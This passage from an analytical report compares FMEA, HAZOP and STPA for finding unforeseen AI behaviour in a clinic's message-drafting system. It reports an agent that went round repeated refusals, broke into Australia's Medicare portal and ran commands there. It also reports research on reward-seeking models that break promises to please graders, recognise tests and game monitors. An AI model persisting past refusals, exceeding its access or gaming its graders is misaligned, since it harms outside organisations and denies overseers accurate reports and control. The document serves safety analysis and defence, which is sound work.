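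| Most effort goes into checking | 30% | 7 |
| Reviewer doubts new findings | 70% | 5 |
| Manager shortens the schedule | 60% | 3 |

The model and the reviewer together find 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the person would have found alone. Siddique's formula gives 90 if the person goes first and the model then looks for gaps, and 88 if three people and the model work separately and combine their lists.

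Siddique says that all these percentages are made up to represent plausible conditions. Multiplying them shows that several moderate effects could combine into a large one, but not that they do. The order of the two best arrangements also depends on an inconsistency. The formula for separate work subtracts 12 points for hazards that everyone overlooks, while the formula for the person who goes first subtracts nothing. Without that deduction, people working separately would find more than 99 of the 100 hazards.

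The evidence for the effects themselves is better, though it comes from other kinds of work. Siddique cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The caseworkers in Los Angeles did worse when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions, and the cancer doctors seemed to adopt GPT-4's view of a case. Safety engineers may resist these effects better because their job is to look for what is missing, but nobody appears to have measured this.

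The clinic could take the precaution without waiting for that measurement. The nurse and the manager would write their own hazard list first and then ask a model what they had missed, just as the STPA required the nurse to judge a message's urgency before seeing the draft. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), physicists, quality engineers and software developers used models in this supporting role, asking ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models for failure modes to add to an expert FMEA of a radiotherapy planning tool.

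With this order, teams lose most of the saving that vendors promise, because people still do the first analysis in full and then have extra suggestions to read. Siddique estimates that using the model only for supporting tasks, such as formatting and checking references to standards, could save a team about 30% of the time it spends on those tasks, with little loss of quality. The clinic has few standards to check and a table that fits on two pages, so it would save only a small part of the 50 hours.

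## Model behaviour that the analyst did not foresee

The clinic's tables contain only hazards that somebody thought of, with or without a model's help. Some hazards are missing because nobody considered how familiar parts would combine, and Leveson developed STPA to find these. Others are missing because the model does something that nobody knew it could or would do. It is much less clear that STPA, HAZOP or FMEA helps with those.

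### Two meanings of "emergent"

Safety engineers use "emergence" for effects that arise from how parts interact, as when the emergency message waits behind finished drafts. A team could predict this kind of system-level emergence from an accurate description of the model, the nurse and the queue.

AI researchers often use "emergent" to describe behaviour that arises inside a model and that its developers neither specified nor foresaw. For example, the clinic's model might write more soothing drafts to patients who sound frightened, because soothing answers earned higher scores in training. An analyst could draw the clinic's control structure correctly in every detail and still have no reason to suspect this.

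STPA's record mostly concerns hazards that emerge from how the parts of a system interact. The computers in the English reactor and the Mars Polar Lander followed specifications that an analyst could have read beforehand. No specification covers everything a language model will write. Whether a behaviour is unforeseen also depends on the analyst. If the supplier already knows from testing that the model produces soothing drafts, the clinic's team may only have to ask.

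### What each method assumes about the model

FMEA requires known functions, HAZOP requires a stated intent, and STPA requires a list of control actions and a system boundary. Four changes at the clinic would undermine these assumptions in different ways. The "grader" in the table is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training.

| Change | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
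| New version can interpret patients' photos | No row for a misread photo | No stated intent for drafts based on photos | No photos among the model's inputs |
| Supplier replaces the model | Occurrence and detection scores describe the old model | Causes and safeguards may no longer apply | Nurse's idea of what the model misses is out of date |
| Model writes whatever its grader seems to reward | Every function passes its tests | Drafts match the intent while someone is checking | Unsafe draft is in the table, but this reason for it is not |
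| Model looks patients up on the web by name | Searching is not a listed function | No node for the search | Outside websites are beyond the boundary |

Replacing the model weakens the STPA least, because most of its requirements concern the clinic's own work. The nurse must still judge urgency before she sees the draft, whichever model wrote it. The change weakens the HAZOP more, because the row for "no" describes a model that by design drafts no reply to possible emergencies and leaves them to the nurse. If the new model drafts replies to those messages too, that hazard disappears, and the table has no row for a calm, complete and wrong reply to a man having a heart attack.

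New abilities are hardest to notice when they come without a new tool. Adding a booking system would require the manager's approval, and someone would probably update the diagram. But a new version of the model could infer from a patient's prescriptions that she is pregnant, and mention it in a draft, without anyone having to approve the new ability.

An STPA team could address the last row of the table by drawing a wider boundary. But web access connects the model to nearly everything, so the team would still have to decide where to stop, and it would base that decision on what it already thinks the model does.

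### A model that follows its grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to anticipate what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

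Ordinary tests can't reliably detect whether a model is trying to please its grader, because as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model acts the same as one that does the task for its own sake. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed by training them on invented documents. They used copies of two versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

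| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents simply drew attention to honesty. The tendency to side with the grader rose on only some of their tasks, and the models tested were unfinished versions that OpenAI did not release in this form. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but not how common it is in the products that clinics buy.

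If a model can recognise tests, testing gives weaker evidence for a hazard analysis. If the model can tell the clinic's invented messages about blood clots from real ones, a good result may show only that the model can produce what testers want. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users and the grader as a test and wrote the code that the users would prefer. They selected their examples, so these do not show how often this happens.

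An analyst who has read the study can add a loss scenario in which the model leaves out its doubts because confident drafts score better. The analyst can record this in STPA as a flawed way of making decisions and in FMEA as a cause, but neither procedure would have led the analyst to it. The idea came from AI theory, where Hubinger and colleagues had described an extreme version in 2019, in which a model behaves perfectly during training and very differently afterwards.

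### Limiting an action whatever the reason for it

Defenders of STPA can reasonably reply that an analyst can prevent an action without knowing why a model would take it. A relief valve on a boiler opens at a set pressure, whether the cause is a stuck burner or a careless operator. Similarly, if the clinic's software sends a reply only after the nurse presses a button, the model can't write to patients by itself, whether a fault, an attacker or a habit from training leads it to try. STPA suits this reasoning because analysts ask when an action would be dangerous before they ask what could cause it, so a team that had never heard of reward-seeking could still decide to require the nurse's approval.

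At the clinic, the reply works well for actions that software can block. The team can withhold web access so that the model cannot search the web for patients' names. Such rules are safer as a short list of what the model may do, because a list of forbidden actions covers only those that somebody thought of.

The reply works less well for drafting, the one action the clinic wants, because a draft that plays down a swollen calf uses the same permission as a good one. As with the calendar agent's rules, software can't judge whether the advice is right. The clinic's better protections therefore work independently of the draft. The nurse judges urgency before seeing it, and a doctor sees every message that mentions a recent operation. Both would still work if the model became more soothing, more persuasive or just worse. However, they cover only urgency and recent operations, the dangers the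 team had in mind, so a draft that persuades a patient not to take a prescribed medicine could pass both.

The benefits office, which has no nurse to check answers, could stop the model from answering questions about deadlines. That would protect the man with the late form regardless of why the model left out the exception, but it would also send many other claimants back to the telephone queue.

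### An agent that went round a refusal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had been using the agent to research public spending on medicines, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The agent met repeated blocks and found a way round them.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics, and found that it could run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.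 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

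An FMEA of the agent would probably have started from a function such as "find figures on medicine spending". The obvious failure modes are that the agent finds no figures or finds wrong ones. The agent broke into a server to perform this function, which fits neither failure mode. The old military prompt about items that fail to stop might have led an analyst to consider that the agent could carry on after a refusal, though a team analysing a research tool might have worried only about wasted computing time.

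HAZOP would have suited the case better if someone had made "agent requests data from an outside website" a node. The intent would be that the agent reads what the site offers to the public. The guide word "other than" then leads to the agent reading files that the public can't see, and "as well as" leads to the agent also writing to the server. The matching entry in an STPA is that the agent sends another request after the website has refused. Either team would have needed to include other people's websites in the system and count harm to their owners as a loss. Teams don't always do this, and the STPA of a generic AI company from the same month listed only losses to the company itself.

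All these entries are easy to write now. A fairer test is to ask which of them rested on facts that OpenAI had before June:

| Finding | Could a team have written it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| A website refuses the agent, and the agent tries another way in | Yes, because websites often refuse automated requests |
| Nobody notices during the run that the agent has left its task | Yes, because STPA asks what feedback each controller receives |
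| Nobody has the job of warning an outside organisation promptly | Yes, if the diagram includes outside organisations |
| The agent changes something on a server it should only read | In general terms |
| The Medicare portal carries out instructions from the public | No, because this was an unknown flaw in somebody else's server |

The "yes" answers still benefit from hindsight. A team in May could have written the entry about refusals, but it would have been one of perhaps hundreds, and nobody can say whether the team would have acted on it. The missing feedback is the most convincing example of something the team could have found in advance, because STPA requires analysts to ask what feedback each controller receives, and they could have answered without predicting the agent's behaviour.

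The case also shows a limit of the reply about blocking actions. OpenAI could have allowed the agent to visit only approved websites, but a list for research on medicine spending might well have included an official portal of Medicare statistics. The agent sent its harmful instructions through the part of that portal open to the public. As with the clinic's drafts, the dangerous action could be distinguished from a permitted one only by checking its content. A rule that the agent must stop after two refusals and wait for a person would have been more likely to prevent the harm. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to understand the agent's motives, although software would have to recognise a refusal, which may arrive as an ordinary error page.

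Reward-seeking may explain the agent's persistence, since training that rewards finished tasks might well discourage an agent from giving up. But the experiment by Højmark and colleagues cannot establish why this agent persisted, because they studied a different model and a different kind of task.

Much of the useful advice was also available without a hazard analysis. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published guidance on agents that recommends explicit limits on what they may plan and do by themselves, live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, and a way to halt them (ASD, 2026). The agency probably didn't know about the case, because the guidance came out five weeks after the breach but almost seven weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. Following the guidance would have given an organisation most of the same safeguards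 as carrying out an STPA, though the STPA might also have identified the refusal as the specific moment to watch for.

OpenAI emailed its warning, which described a "security vulnerability", to an address for tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The agency's page *Report a cyber security system risk* is not for reporting cyber-attacks, which have a separate government form. Neither route clearly covers a company reporting that its own agent has broken in. An analyst at the agency could have found this gap by asking how an outsider would report such a break-in, but few would have thought to ask before 2026.

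Later disclosures make the behaviour much harder to call unforeseen. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has named four Australian agencies whose systems its models accessed in June. According to Fortune (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and another group attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In October, OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Analysts assessing an agent with web access now have precedents that they largely lacked in early 2026.

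### Faults in agent software

Most recorded faults in agents are more ordinary than break-ins. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 problem reports and fixes from 40 agent projects on GitHub. They sorted a sample of 385 faults into 34 types. The most common cause, at 28%, was data in a form the receiving software did not expect. Another 22% came from changes in other software the agent relied on. Less common problems included logins that expired without renewal and mistakes in converting dates.

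A competent FMEA team would probably have listed most faults of this sort. "Read the tool's output" and "stay logged in" are functions with obvious failure modes, and a team can ask what happens if an outside service changes. Mismatched data and changed software together account for half the sample. Nobody has tested whether analysts would predict these faults if given the designs of the 40 projects without the fault reports. The experiment would be practical because the faults are already recorded.

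The sample provides little information about people, however, because 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks, the general toolkits programmers use to build agents, and only 37 came from finished applications. Shah and colleagues also included only closed reports, so the sample over-represents problems that somebody noticed and dealt with. When an agent obtains data by breaking into a server, its software has worked, so there is no error message to report.

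In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compare 1,196 failures from GitHub with 397 from research papers. The papers emphasise faulty planning and reasoning, while the GitHub failures cluster in the stage where the agent carries out its plan with tools and outside services. Li et al. acknowledge that this difference may come from what people report in each place. Even so, a team that prepared for its analysis by reading only papers would probably neglect the connections between the agent and other software, and one that read only GitHub reports would probably neglect bad plans.

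They also separate failures by who or what was responsible. An agent might keep repeating a failed request because it ignores the error message, or because the outside service has changed and no longer accepts a valid request. An FMEA could put both in one row called "repeated failed requests". That row would be correct but not very helpful, because the first failure needs a limit on retries and the second needs a check for changes to the service.

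Behaviour that comes from the model itself is harder to list in advance. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read through 900 test runs in which three models worked with files, spreadsheets and databases. Four patterns kept coming back, and each fits a HAZOP guide word:

| Pattern in the tests | Guide word | Deviation a team might have written |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses how a database is organised | Before | Agent writes its query before it has looked at the database |
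| Agent replaces a missing item with a plausible one | Other than | Agent reports on a different item from the one requested |
| Irrelevant data misleads the agent | As well as | Agent uses other data as well as the right data |
| Agent sends malformed requests or gets stuck repeating itself during heavy work | Part of | Request lacks something the tool needs |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because whoever fills in such a table already knows the patterns. Guide words are so broad that nearly any behaviour fits one of them afterwards, just as nearly any risk fits under a heading in a harm taxonomy. The guide word "other than" could lead a team to consider an agent that substitutes a similar customer for a missing one, but it could equally lead them to consider a hundred substitutions that never happen. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may have other weaknesses.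 The test runs are useful mainly for deciding which deviations to take seriously, and a team could do that from the results without holding a HAZOP.

### Whether taxonomies do better

Here too, a taxonomy is useful because it does not depend on any diagram. The AI Risk Repository, for example, includes AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with people's, which FMEA and HAZOP would cover only if somebody had added a row or a guide word for it. A current list is therefore probably the easiest way to find out about behaviour that has occurred elsewhere but not yet at the clinic.

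How well a list covers new behaviour depends on what its compilers had seen. Li and colleagues compared their 65 types of failure with MAST, an earlier taxonomy of 14 ways in which groups of AI agents go wrong. They report that 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they inspected 50 failures one by one, they judged that 39 did not fit MAST, more than the 33 expected from the comparison of types. These figures exaggerate how quickly a taxonomy goes out of date, because MAST concerns coordination between agents, which leaves many failures of single agents outside its scope, and because the newer taxonomy was adjusted to fit the GitHub failures.

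A survey of 145 developers by Shah and colleagues gives a more favourable picture, with 84% reporting that the group's taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Developers who saw gaps mentioned problems between agents and errors of meaning. The latter, where the software runs correctly but the agent has misunderstood something, matter most at the clinic.

Like the procedures, taxonomies based on records can miss new behaviour, because nobody can record behaviour before it first occurs. Broad headings from theorists can cover it, but only as a general warning. A team at OpenAI that read about conflicting goals in May 2026 would still have had to connect that heading with an agent, a public website and a refusal. Making that connection is closer to the purpose of STPA and HAZOP than to that of a taxonomy.

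### Testing, monitoring and repeated analysis

Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted, provided that whoever reads the results looks beyond the failures they expected. The clinic could run a two-week silent trial in which a new model drafts replies to real messages, nurses write their own without seeing the drafts, and a doctor compares the two. Real messages would give the model fewer signs that it was being tested than invented ones would, and would include patients' real spelling, worries and odd requests. A silent trial can't show how nurses behave once they rely on the drafts, so the clinic would need to monitor that separately.

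The clinic can't repeat the experiment with the promises, because that requires retraining copies of the model. The supplier could, and the manager could ask for the result. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a model to behave better may only teach it what graders reward in particular settings. A supplier's claim to have trained the problem away is therefore weaker evidence than a test in which the model had reason to believe the grader wanted something else.

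Monitoring catches what the tests missed, but its value depends on how quickly somebody acts. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company failed to discover or disclose two other incidents, which it rated "critical", until months later. A delay of weeks may be tolerable if an agent has read some program settings, but a patient with a blood clot may have only hours. The clinic would need a same-day check, such as a nurse phoning a few of the patients it has told to wait.

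According to Højmark and colleagues, the graders whose approval a model may seek also include automated monitors that run during use. If the clinic's monitor flags drafts without a sentence about urgent care, a reward-seeking model could add the sentence to every draft, even where it makes no sense, and nurses would stop reading it. A model would find it harder to get good results from the telephone calls in this way, because they measure what happened to the patient.

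Repeating the analysis after a model change helps most if the team knows which parts to redo. The clinic would clear the old occurrence and detection scores from its FMEA. It would check each stated intent in the HAZOP against what the new model does, starting with the rule on emergencies. For the STPA, it would identify what the new model can read, write and reach that the old one couldn't, and tell the nurses what has changed. This should take far less time than the 50 hours that Google's small analysis took, if the team kept a full record of what it considered the first time.

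An analyst has good reason to reopen the analysis when the model changes, the supplier changes its instructions to the model, the clinic connects a new tool, or another organisation reports an incident. The news from Australia, for example, would have been a good reason for any organisation with a web-connected agent to reopen its analysis that week, even if its own agent had not changed.

### Why the methods give no likelihood

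These methods don't establish how likely an unforeseen behaviour is. STPA doesn't include probability estimates, and HAZOP teams can judge probability only from experience. FMEA requires an occurrence score, but a team that enters 1, the lowest score, because it has never seen a behaviour is treating its lack of experience as evidence of safety.

Tests can set an upper limit on how often a behaviour that someone has defined occurs. If the model shows the behaviour on any one message with probability p, and messages are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3 divided by n. After 300 clean tests, the clinic could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. At 200 messages a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost two cases a day. To show that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one message in 10,000, the clinic would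 need about 30,000 clean tests.

Even that limit holds only if the test messages resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and neither is certain. A reward-seeking model may behave differently outside tests, and the old count doesn't apply to a replacement model. Counting also requires knowing what to look for. A doctor can count the drafts that miss a blood clot, but she may read several cases of a behaviour that nobody has described without noticing, so she can't report that there were none.

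Rare behaviour also becomes likely when a developer runs a model enough times. Something that happens once in 100 million runs would happen about 20 times in two billion. A developer with billions of runs should therefore expect behaviour that its staff have never seen, although they can't use this arithmetic or a hazard analysis to predict what it will be.

A team can still decide whether to grant some permissions without estimating a likelihood, by comparing the worst result of each permission with its benefit. Web access would help the clinic's nurse very little and could expose patients' names, so the manager can refuse it. Deciding whether to allow the drafts is harder because the clinic wants them, they can do serious harm, and nobody can calculate how often a new kind of bad draft will appear.
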